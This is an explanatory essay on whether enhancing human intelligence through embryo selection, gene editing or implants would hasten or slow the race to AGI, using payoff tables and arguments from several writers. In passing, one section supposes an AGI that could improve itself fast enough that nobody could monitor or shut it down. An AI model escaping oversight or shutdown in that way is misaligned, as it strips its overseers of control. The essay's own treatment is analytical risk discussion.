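# Would smarter humans speed up or slow down the race to AGI?

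## What the question asks, and how people might be made smarter

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence disagree about what would happen if people became much more intelligent. Some expect smarter people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, because they would be better at hard intellectual problems like this one. Others expect them to also see the dangers sooner and agree to hold back.

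AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. AI research divides roughly into capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful, and alignment research, which aims to make them reliably pursue what people intend. In this debate, a race is a contest in which developers or states cut precautions because a rival may reach AGI first. Two companies that both work fast are racing in this sense only once fear of the other makes one of them skip a test it would otherwise have run.

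### Two laboratories

A race of this kind is a coordination failure, in which everyone ends up worse off because each acts alone than they could have been by acting together. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose laboratories A and B must each choose between taking care and hurrying, with the payoffs below (A's payoff is listed first, and higher is better).

| | B takes care | B hurries |
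|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by hurrying and only 3 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by taking care. Hurrying pays better in both cases, and B faces the same numbers, so both hurry and both end up with 1, although each would have preferred the 3. Neither laboratory has reasoned badly. Cleverer directors who faced these payoffs, and cared about nothing else, would do the same. (How real people play the game is a matter for experiment.)

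The outcome could change if the numbers changed. An enforceable agreement that takes more than 1 point from any laboratory caught hurrying makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose instead that A and B both realise a hurried victory might well end in disaster, so that the 4 falls to 2. Each now prefers care if the other takes care, but still prefers hurrying if the other hurries, since 1 beats 0. Both would therefore have to see the danger and trust each other. The value of losing, set here at 0, also matters, because two laboratories with similar aims would mind losing less than two hostile states would. A formal model of the race uses the term "enmity" for how much a competitor loses if a rival wins safely instead of itself.

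"Speeding up the race" can therefore mean an earlier date for AGI, fewer precautions on the way to it, or weaker agreements between rivals. Smarter humans could affect each of these differently. Enhanced engineers might bring AGI forward by five years and also make safety testing so cheap that nobody skips it. Or they might invent ways to hide a large training run, which would wreck a treaty without changing the date. The effect also depends on which kinds of work speed up most. Differential acceleration means speeding up one kind of work more than another, such as alignment research more than capabilities research.

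### What IQ measures

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems limited by thinking rather than by money or equipment. In practice, researchers measure it by IQ, a score from tests of reasoning, vocabulary, memory and mental speed. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 740 scores above 145, three standard deviations up.

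Because so few people have very high scores, a small rise in the average greatly increases their number. In a country of 100 million adults, about 135,000 score above 145. If everyone's score rose by 5 points, about 383,000 would, nearly three times as many. The number above 160 would go from roughly 3,200 to 12,300, nearly four times as many. Shifts of this size have happened. Average test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

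In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement and posts as tsvibt, calls IQ a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, but one good enough to work with. Benson-Tilsen also wants creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement, which IQ tests capture poorly or not at all. *SRG 4* lists as an open question how IQ relates to "the ability to avoid catastrophic errors", which may matter most for the AGI race.

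### Choosing among embryos

Human intelligence amplification, or enhancement for short, is any method that makes living or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Reprogenetics covers the methods that let parents select or alter their future children's genes. Embryo selection is the only method discussed here that parents can buy now.

A couple who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) may have up to ten embryos. A company reads the DNA of a few cells from each and adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait of the person the embryo would become. Doctors then implant the embryo with the best score. The company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected this way in 2021, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

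Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. They simulated 10 million couples and assumed that the predicted IQs of each couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos was 11.5 points above a random one, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their results. The same assumption gives a gain of 4.2 points for the best of two, 18.8 for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000. Going from ten embryos to 100 therefore adds 7.3 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 5.5. The independent researcher Gwern explains in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that the gains shrink because the eleventh embryo has a fair chance of being the best so far, while the 101st has a chance of only about one in 100 and, even if it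 is the best, will be better by very little.

Everything else depends on how good the score is. The expected gain in IQ points is approximately

15 × √(R² ÷ 2) × m

where R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts and m is how far, in standard deviations, the best of the available embryos stands above the average one (1.54 for ten embryos). The division by two is there because siblings differ by only half the genetic variance of the whole population. The 7.5 points that Shulman and Bostrom assumed correspond to a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ. No company has one.

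Nucleus Genomics, an American firm, launched its embryo selection service in June 2025 for $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. In September 2026 it presented new models and estimated a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the top and bottom of ten embryos. By that estimate, parents would gain about 7.2 points from selection. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that their alternative is an average embryo, not the worst one. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a large study of siblings to estimate a lower maximum gain.

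| Estimate | Share of variation predicted | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, assumption | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Gwern, upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 model | 19% | 7.2 points |
| Gusev, upper limit | 14% | 6 points |
| Gusev, best score when he wrote | 4.9% | 3.6 points (from the formula) |

Nucleus thus reports a better score than Gusev thought possible. Part of the gap may come from the tests, because a short, noisy IQ test makes genes look less predictive than they are. Gwern's limit rises from 33% to 44% with better testing. But the Nucleus figures come from a mathematical model, checked against about 40,000 adult siblings of European ancestry, and nobody has followed children born from selected embryos to see how they turn out. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, found that the company had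 not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already advised in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists themselves are divided.

Gusev also questions what the scores measure. Most come from studies that compare unrelated people, so they mix a variant's effect on the child with anything else associated with that variant in the parents and the home. In an analysis of UK Biobank, a British health database, Young and colleagues found that these two components were negatively correlated for IQ, at about −0.59. Gusev doesn't claim to know why, but he takes this as a sign that geneticists don't yet understand their own predictors. He also notes that one person's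 IQ score typically changes by 8 points within a month, which is more than the whole gain from selection.

Losses during IVF reduce the gain further. The median patient has around five embryos rather than ten, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the scores available in 2016, Gwern found that a nominal gain of 3 points shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 after these losses. He also doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose. If 10% did, and all their children gained a full 5 points, the number of people with IQs above 145 would rise by about 18%, whereas it would nearly triple if everyone gained 5 points.

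### Larger changes

Iterated embryo selection would get past the limit on embryo numbers. Laboratory staff would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, cross these to make new embryos, and start again, so that many generations fit into a few years. Benson-Tilsen estimates the gain from a score that predicts 12% of the variation in IQ. Such a score correlates with IQ at about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third, so raising it by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The dispute over accuracy matters less at this scale, because even Gusev's 4.9% would give about 33 points by the same arithmetic, which is more than two standard deviations. Nucleus's 19% would give about 65. All of these estimates depend on genetic effects continuing to add up far outside the range in which anyone has observed them.

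As of 2026, this is still at the research stage because biologists cannot yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is giving cells the chemical marks on DNA that they need for healthy development. Shulman and Bostrom also note the social drawback that children would be less closely related to their parents, because the process needs a large pool of donors to avoid inbreeding.

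Editing an embryo's genes would also raise the maximum possible gain in intelligence. Denecke and Korpan (2025), in *How to Make Superbabies*, calculate that 500 edits would add about 50 IQ points, while choosing the best of 500 embryos would add about 12. They run a company in the field, and their figure comes from a simulation. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited children in 2018, but Denecke and Korpan estimate that the one-day window after fertilisation allows perhaps five edits. Making hundreds would require editing stem cells and then growing an embryo from them, which nobody has done in humans. Editors would also have to change the variants that cause differences in intelligence, whereas a genetic score can predict those differences without anyone knowing which variants cause them.

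Both of these methods produce babies, who then need about two decades to grow up. Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait. Denecke and Korpan proposed this in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023). They expect only half of the edits to succeed in an average cell, and a successful edit to have half the effect it would have had before birth, since many of the genes act while the brain is developing. After some smaller losses, adults would get 21% of the benefit an embryo would. Given the genetic data they had, that would reduce the maximum gain from about 30 IQ points to about 6. They think a database of 3 million people who had taken IQ tests could raise the gain above 100 points, whereas Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. The practical obstacle is getting editing molecules into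 about 200 billion brain cells when most of what doctors inject ends up in the liver. Denecke and Korpan had not begun their mouse studies when they wrote.

Of the proposed ways to make people smarter, brain implants have the weakest case. They have helped paralysed people communicate and move robot arms, but no implant has raised anyone's IQ. Benson-Tilsen estimates that current devices make fewer than 10,000 connections and that improving problem-solving substantially would probably take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

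### How the debate developed

The idea that enhancement might affect AI risk developed on internet forums alongside the technical proposals. Carl Shulman described repeated embryo selection in 2009, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection*. By 2013 people were arguing about the numbers in threads such as *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, where a commenter estimated from the data then available that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain under 3 points. That October the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced Shulman and Bostrom's preprint in *New Paper* (2013). A year later, commenters on *SRG 4* raised both sides of the present disagreement. One suggested that enhancement could lower the risk of human extinction by producing people clever enough to deal with it, and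 another replied that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. The question then got little sustained attention until Benson-Tilsen took it up. He had always assumed that more brainpower was good for humanity, but after he began working on enhancement, several people asked him whether it would just supply more talent for building AGI. In November 2025 he gave his reasons for thinking it would help on balance, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, and asked for counterarguments. He published a second part, subtitled "Why it hurts", on 8 January 2026.

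## The case that smarter people would speed up the race

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a short post on whether enhancement would improve the odds of "friendly AI", meaning AGI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. He leaned, unhappily, towards thinking it would make them worse.

Muehlhauser weighed five considerations. One was that friendly AI might require a large team of people with IQs above 200, while researchers with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unfriendly AI by trial and error, given a few more decades and plenty of computing power. In that case, enhancement would be almost indispensable. He doubted that friendly AI was that hard. He thought people in the 130 to 170 range could build it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and did not have to compete with people attempting the easier task of building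 any AGI at all. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill.

Enhancement might also give people those qualities, so that more of them noticed the danger and acted sensibly. But Muehlhauser wasn't confident that either quality rises predictably once IQ passes about 140. He knew too many very clever people who would welcome, for example, an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that could produce something, which is greatest for random noise). He also cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how people can have a high IQ without being rational. On the other side, he cited a study that he thought showed atheism increasing with IQ above 140. After a reader objected, he agreed that the study showed only that the most eminent scientists are less religious than other scientists.

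Safety researchers would gain an advantage if they alone had the technology, but Muehlhauser thought it would be very hard to keep secret. He could imagine an exception if the method carried something like a 10% risk of cancer, which committed altruists might accept and most AI researchers might not. Carl Shulman had suggested to him that enhancement would make AI development depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. Muehlhauser agreed, but didn't expect this to change the outcome. He gave the most weight to the doubt about philosophical skill and to the likelihood that a powerful method would spread widely and speed up science and the economy as a whole. He suspected that the world would be safer if they advanced more slowly.

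One reader replied that a team with IQs of 200 would at least be more likely than one with IQs of 150 to be right when it believed its AI was friendly. That helps only if the careful team finishes first.

### Which research would gain most

Benson-Tilsen gives the most detailed version of the case, although he favours enhancement and argues in *New cause area* (2026) that reprogenetics deserves more resources. He wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to look for reasons that could change his mind. He doesn't believe many of the reasons he lists, at least as worded, but says some give him "real pause".

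He assumes that enhancement adds 30 to 50 IQ points and is available to anyone, which rules out the reply that only responsible people would benefit. He also assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless researchers had already solved alignment, which he considers extremely difficult. On these assumptions, any advance in capabilities brings the danger closer, and enhancement does harm if it speeds up dangerous work more than work that could prevent disaster.

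Benson-Tilsen places capabilities research on a spectrum from "Blue" to "Red". Blue research explores new ideas about how minds might work, often on an ordinary computer. Red research takes ideas that already work and tries them at enormous scale, in data centres full of specialised chips. He thinks a large training run is more likely than exploratory research to trigger a sudden leap to AGI at any given moment, but that exploratory research does more to bring AGI closer in the long term.

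Exploratory research would probably gain more from smarter people, because it depends mostly on very hard ideas, while large-scale training also needs money, electricity and construction. A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this could matter. If hard thinking takes up a share f of the time a project needs, and smarter people think s times as fast, the whole project goes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

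times as fast. The table applies the rule to people who think three times as fast. The shares are invented for illustration.

| Work | Share of time spent on hard thinking | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory AI research | 90% | 2.5 times |
| Large-scale training | 50% | 1.5 times |
| Persuasion and regulation | 10% | 1.07 times |

Smart people may also prefer exploratory research. Benson-Tilsen suspects that they like technical, ambitious puzzles they can work on alone, and that society offers them few other places to fit in. Many small groups now do this research in isolation, and a few difficult new ideas might let them combine their results, which could make further progress easier. Alignment research has far fewer groups whose results could be combined.

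Theoretical work is also harder to regulate than large-scale computing. Inspectors can look for a large data centre's chips, power supply and waste heat, but a theorist working on a laptop leaves no such signs. Legislators would struggle even to define which theories to ban.

Large-scale training would gain less from better ideas, but its high salaries and prestige could attract more of the people who have them. Benson-Tilsen notes that researchers keep joining such projects even though warnings about AGI are now common. He thinks enhanced children who grow up with both the warnings and the salaries might make the same choice. The companies could recruit them more effectively than anyone else, and a few rich companies can also put concentrated pressure on a legislature. Some companies might even hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them. But all this evidence comes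 from people of present-day intelligence, and it would be misleading if much smarter people took the warnings more seriously.

### Why regulation would fall behind

*HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that explanations of why AGI might be dangerous already exist, so no brilliant new idea is needed. It says the slow part is taking them to one official or voter after another. The listeners then need time to understand the danger, cope with how it makes them feel and decide what to do. Most of them are already alive and would get little or no enhancement. Political action also takes time because legislators have other business and diplomats have to wait for one another.

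The same holds for changes in what people care about. Persuading a researcher to give up a career takes patience and the ability to sympathise with someone while opposing them, which Benson-Tilsen thinks is only partly related to IQ.

A modest difference in speed could have a sudden effect. Benson-Tilsen compares AGI research to tax evasion and media piracy, where the authorities may lose control once evasion becomes easy enough. Suppose that a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and that inspectors can find any cluster of 10,000 or more. Better algorithms halve the number of chips needed every two years, and better detection halves the smallest cluster inspectors can find every four years. After about 13 years, the dangerous run needs too few chips for inspectors to find. If enhancement doubles the researchers' pace but not the inspectors', this happens after about four and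 a half years. If it doubles both, this takes between six and seven years. Equal help for the two sides still halves the time available, because the researchers were already improving faster.

Enhanced people might also be hard to govern as individuals, because schools, laws and professions developed around people of roughly the present range of ability. Teachers might not pass on their values to children who think very differently from them, and colleagues might not notice when a much smarter person was mistaken or lying. The standard arguments about AGI might also not persuade people who differ from those persuaded so far.

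Enhancement could also cause political problems. Citizens might quarrel bitterly over who should have it, and governments might clash when one allowed what another banned. Either dispute would use up attention and goodwill needed for an agreement on AGI. People without enhancement might conclude that the future no longer belonged to them and stop trying to influence it.

This also answers a popular argument for enhancement known as the reversal test. According to that argument, anyone who objects to raising intelligence should say whether lowering it would be an improvement and, if not, explain why the present level is best. Benson-Tilsen argues that institutions have adapted to the present level, so moving away from it quickly would weaken them. This objection applies mainly to rapid change. A technology that works on embryos would give institutions about two decades to adjust before the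 first enhanced people became adults, and longer before there were many of them.

### Why alignment research would gain less

Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why smarter people would help alignment less than exploratory capabilities research, even though alignment also depends on hard ideas.

Capabilities researchers can always see what current systems do badly, try a fix and find out whether it worked. He believes that most of the important alignment problems will appear only in an AGI, so experiments on existing systems reveal little about them. Researchers still lack the concepts to describe some of these problems, so they don't know which questions to ask.

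Ideas in capabilities research can also be combined. A new training method may work with many model designs and many datasets. With ten methods, ten designs and ten datasets, there are 1,000 combinations to try, and an eleventh method adds another 100. Many researchers can divide up this work. Advances in chips, algorithms or neuroscience add still more combinations, and they are more likely to help someone build a mind of any sort than a safe one.

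Progress in alignment often means learning why some approach cannot work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Theorists have proved that whole families of proof strategies cannot settle it, and a newcomer who hasn't learned these results will probably waste time on a strategy that must fail. If alignment is similar, each researcher has to absorb most of what others have ruled out before contributing anything, and extra researchers will often repeat one another's work. He is not sure that the history of P versus NP went this way.

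Alignment may also depend more on abilities that IQ tests miss. Researchers need the patience to keep working on a question without feedback, the humility to look for flaws in their own solutions, and the discipline to drop interesting work that doesn't help. They also have to stay sane while thinking about frightening and strange things. If work that depends on these qualities takes up half the time needed for alignment, people who think three times as fast would speed it up only 1.5 times, by the same rule as before.

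Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment needs a few extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research can also use many who are only somewhat more intelligent. If so, methods that raise intelligence slightly are more worrying than methods that raise it a lot. Choosing among ten embryos, for a gain of perhaps 7 IQ points, would mostly produce people who are somewhat more intelligent. Iterated selection or extensive editing, if either worked, could produce extremely intelligent people.

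AGI could still arrive before alignment is solved even if smarter people sped up both kinds of research equally. Suppose capabilities research needs 20 more years to reach AGI and alignment needs 40. Doubling the speed of both would bring AGI in 10 years and alignment in 20. If a treaty still takes 15 years to negotiate, it would then come five years after AGI instead of five years before. Benson-Tilsen adds that even a plan to build a safe AGI first would probably require advances in capabilities, so the people following it would have to do the dangerous research as well as the alignment work.

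The weakest part of the argument is the claim about feedback. If today's systems already show early forms of the problems that matter, alignment researchers can also run informative experiments and divide them up. Greater intelligence would then help alignment research in much the same way as it would help capabilities research.

### Coordination failures and plain mistakes

Most of the argument so far is about research speeding up without safeguards keeping pace, rather than about coordination failures. One test for a coordination failure is whether the people involved would welcome an agreement that bound everyone to the same rule.

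Incentives are the clearest reason to expect smarter people to speed up the race. *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that society pays people well for results that somebody can sell soon, and hardly at all for benefits that everyone will share decades later. Solving alignment, regulating AGI and deciding not to build it all have benefits of the second kind. Smarter people will tend to do the work that pays, even if they would like the world to be safer.

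Benson-Tilsen also describes long-term cooperation as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry, so each may settle for a hare. Laboratories A and B were in this position once both realised that a hurried victory was worth only 2. Taking care then earned each laboratory 3 if the other also took care and 0 if it didn't, while hurrying earned 2 if the other took care and 1 if it didn't. If A believes that B will take care with probability p, taking care is worth 3p on average and hurrying is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Taking care is therefore the better choice only when p is greater than one half.

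In a society with a lot of fraud and injustice, p will be low, because people have learned that others don't reciprocate honesty. Benson-Tilsen also fears that people who have lost faith in the long-term future may care less about losing it, which would make the money and excitement of AGI research more attractive by comparison. If this raised the value of a hurried victory from 2 back to 4, both laboratories would again hurry, regardless of what they expected of each other.

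Other steps in his argument involve plain mistakes. Since there are good reasons to be wary of enhancement, the first people to use it may be unusually reckless, selfish or contemptuous of rules. A government that defied an international ban on enhancement might also defy a ban on AGI, and a government that forced enhancement on its citizens might also force them to work on AGI. Parents who chose enhancement early might be enthusiastic about technology in general and raise their children to feel the same way. Those children might grow up with little loyalty to society if other people persecuted them.

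Very intelligent people may also overrate themselves because they are always the cleverest in the room. An early group of them might form a close community and make the same errors together, and nobody outside it might feel qualified to object. Society might trust them too much, and they could persuade it to let them build AGI. The concern about reckless early users would fade once ordinary families were using enhancement, but the concern about overconfidence would remain.

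The table applies the test to the main steps.

| Step | What drives it | Would those involved welcome a binding agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists publish exploratory ideas | Curiosity, or a belief that AGI will be safe | Only those who already see the danger |
| Engineers join large training projects | Pay, status, and the thought that someone else would take the job | Yes, if they fear the result |
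| Laboratories skip precautions | Fear that a rival will finish first | Yes |
| Talented people avoid alignment research | Better rewards elsewhere | Yes, if it paid for the work |
| Alignment gains less from extra brainpower | The nature of the problem | It would not change the problem |
| Regulation falls behind | The time that persuasion takes | Yes, but the agreement itself comes too late |
| Overconfident people press on | Bad judgement | No, because they think they are right |

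Greater intelligence might in principle correct the mistakes, since a clever enough theorist could notice the danger in a theory before publishing it. It helps less when people are driven by pay or fear of a rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the strongest form of the case, therefore, enhanced people could all be well-meaning and correct about the risks, and still build AGI sooner because none of them could safely stop alone.

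### Intelligence without wisdom

Even in the optimistic first part of his essay, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that people sell cigarettes, once sold leaded petrol, and do capabilities research, and that with more power they could do more of each. In the second part, he asks readers to imagine a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if it also gained an adult's self-control, but otherwise the result would be disastrous. Enhancement that raised IQ but not wisdom might do something similar to humanity.

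It might well take that form, because a polygenic score has to start from a trait that researchers can measure in large numbers of people. One commenter on the essay considered this the best argument against enhancement, and noted that there is no wisdom test comparable to an IQ test. Benson-Tilsen replied that he would like to work out how to measure wisdom, and that better ideas and some extra intelligence might increase wisdom.

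The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the general argument in 2008. They held that it is much easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good, and that science gives ever smaller groups the means to kill millions. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use those means. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so bring that danger nearer. Moral enhancement, meaning biological changes that made people more altruistic and just, might remove the danger, but nobody knew how to achieve it on nearly the necessary scale. Until somebody did, they argued, faster science was "in one respect for the worse". They thought moral enhancement should be compulsory if a safe and effective method appeared.

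Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, disputed the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. Persson and Savulescu had used the example of a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 within a couple of minutes, and said that one can almost never save 32 lives so quickly. Harris answered with the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. He also argued that a vaccine takes no longer to administer than a gun takes to fire, and that guns, like vaccines, took a long time to develop.

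Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that such rescues need a special opportunity. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few will ever be beside a bomber. Harris had mentioned aid to poor countries, and they accepted that a typical person in a rich country could save about 1,350 lives through donations. But they argued that this is possible only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built good charities. A fair comparison would include hypothetical agencies that killed people just as efficiently for a small fee. The campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released the virus in the major airports could start an epidemic much faster.

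Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if any one card is removed but may still fall if one card is held in place. A killer destroys everything good in the victim's future, while a rescuer secures only one of the many conditions for that future. The argument is stronger for humanity as a whole, because one act could end humanity but no single act could make it safe forever. Harris himself had written that nobody can ensure safety. Persson and Savulescu's argument is stronger than his on this point.

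Harris is more persuasive about the harm done by delay. People die every day of causes that faster science might prevent, and it might also protect humanity from asteroids, new diseases and engineered viruses. He adds that many disasters come from incompetence. The astronomer Martin Rees had warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and cognitive enhancement seems a better remedy for incompetence than moral enhancement. Harris also thinks the two kinds of enhancement overlap. Racial prejudice, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which education and clearer thinking can correct. Yet he concedes that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, which limits how far knowledge can improve their behaviour.

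Fenton argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* that biological moral enhancement would itself require a great deal of new science, so slowing science down would delay it too. Gordon and Ragonese later extended Harris's complaint about delay in the same way in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small prize, which they thought it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replied that the prize is small only for people who already live well, and that refusing to enter can also be fatal, because humanity might fail to stop climate change without more capable scientists and politicians.

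Persson and Savulescu answered Fenton that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. They told Harris that they had never proposed pausing cognitive enhancement, since they needed fast science to discover moral enhancement in time, and asked why we can't have both kinds of enhancement. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon go further in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, arguing that the two aims can't be cleanly separated because anyone trying to make a person think well must also aim at certain moral goods.

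All sides in this dispute accept that cognitive enhancement would speed up science. They disagree about whether defences would keep up, which is harder with AGI than in Harris's examples. Doctors can develop a vaccine after the first people fall ill, but on Benson-Tilsen's assumptions alignment has to work before anyone builds the first AGI. Persson and Savulescu list artificial intelligence among the technologies that could destroy life on Earth, and the danger doesn't require malice, since a single careless laboratory would be enough.

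That makes the number of capable laboratories important. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 10% chance of being careless enough to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Raising everyone's IQ by 5 points would nearly triple the number of people above 145, so suppose there are then 15 capable laboratories. If their greater intelligence halved each one's chance of causing a disaster to 5%, the total risk would still rise to about 54%. It would stay at 41% only if each laboratory's chance fell by about two thirds, to 3.5%. The actual increase in the number of laboratories would probably be smaller for large-scale training, where money also limits entry, than for exploratory research.

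## The case that smarter people would slow it down

In the example with 15 laboratories, greater intelligence made each one more careful but left them all in the race. Benson-Tilsen argues in the first part of his essay that enough intelligence would make many of the people in charge want to leave the race. He says most of them don't want everyone to die, and wouldn't want to build AGI if they understood that it would kill them too. He thinks smarter people would be more likely to understand this because they find it easier to work out where their actions lead.

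He compares this to the start of a pandemic. A thousand cases that double every five days become a million in 50 days. Most people have to calculate this, but someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight sees it immediately and knows how soon to worry. An AI researcher with the same fluency might see that an AI could have almost any goal and could improve itself very quickly, and conclude that nobody could reliably monitor it or shut it down.

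Smarter people would slow the race only if AGI is dangerous, people can discover the danger by reasoning, and those who discover it change what they do. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the danger is real. If it isn't, smarter people will correctly see no reason to stop, and enhancement will bring AGI sooner. The pandemic is an imperfect guide to whether reasoning is enough, because epidemiologists can learn from earlier epidemics, but nobody has seen an AGI. How often able people recognise the danger is an empirical question.

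### From seeing the danger to stopping

Benson-Tilsen expects much smarter researchers to be frightened of AGI, because knowledge can make an abstract danger feel close. Anyone about to be injected with a needle just used on a patient with HIV would be frightened, although nobody can see the virus. Upton Sinclair remarked that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that this applies to very smart people. But he thinks self-deception has limits, because people who easily ignore something abstract that may happen in 20 years still rarely jump off a roof believing they can fly.

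But a patient who refuses the needle is safe, whereas a laboratory that refuses to build AGI can still die from the one its rival builds. This is where coordination can fail even among people who all see the danger. Take laboratories A and B with their original payoffs, and suppose both directors believe that hurrying has a chance q of killing everyone, which is worth −10 to each of them. If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 − 14q on average by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets −10q by taking care and 1 − 11q by hurrying. Taking care is then the better choice for A only if the probability that B will take care is greater than

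(1 − q) ÷ 13q

| Believed chance that hurrying kills everyone | How likely B must be to take care before A should |
|---|---|
| 5% | A should hurry even if B is certain to take care |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 100% | Any chance at all is enough |

The numbers are invented, but they show that recognising the danger could help a great deal. Two directors who put the risk at 30% need very little trust in each other to hold back. Yet if A is sure that B will hurry, A still gains by hurrying at any risk short of certainty, because a disaster would harm A whether or not A hurried. This assumes that the danger is the same whether one laboratory hurries or both do. If A's hurrying raised the risk from 30% to more than about 36%, A would do better to hold back.

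For the race to slow down, all the serious competitors also have to see the danger. If there are five laboratories and each director has an independent 90% chance of seeing it, the chance that all five do is 59%. The case that smarter people would slow the race therefore depends on what others could do about any director who doesn't see the danger.

### Critics who are hard to dismiss

Benson-Tilsen jokingly calls one way smarter people might slow AGI research "Proof by Intimidation". A capabilities researcher can now dismiss warnings from other smart people by saying that they don't understand AI and are irrationally afraid of it. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would be much harder if many people were obviously smarter than the researcher and knew more about AI, and almost all of them said that nobody should build AGI. Researchers would find it harder to keep up their own morale and one another's.

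He admits that enhancement would also produce people who are less able than the very smartest, and that the labs could recruit them. But he thinks opinion would still turn against AGI if enough of the very smartest worked out the danger for themselves.

Deference to the smartest people could influence even a researcher who couldn't follow the argument about AGI, or didn't want to. But it would slow the race only if those people nearly all agreed that AGI was dangerous. If high salaries drew some of them into AI labs, there would be geniuses on both sides, and a researcher could choose which to believe. Critics would also be easier to discount if they had all grown up in one close community than if they had reached the same view separately. And if the smartest people wrongly concluded that AGI was safe, the same deference would speed the race up.

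### Majorities and treaties

Societies usually restrain dangerous behaviour through a strong majority that disapproves of it. Benson-Tilsen believes most people don't want anyone to build AGI and that a minority is trying to build it anyway. Enhancing only a few people's intelligence could make this worse, because that minority might get access to the enhancement, or the enhanced few might start to ignore everyone else's rules. Enhancement available to everyone would also make the majority better at regulating the minority, and perhaps at deciding what to forbid.

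This benefit would come late, because enhancement would at first strengthen a minority. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that the first users would be a few rich people, but he expects reprogenetics eventually to become affordable for many, quite possibly cheaper than IVF is now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect smarter people to be better at restraining AI development. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* describes policies, treaties, professional rules and social norms as difficult problems in their own right, which smarter people would have a better chance of solving. Benson-Tilsen similarly says that nobody knows how to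 persuade almost everyone not to build AGI for 100 years.

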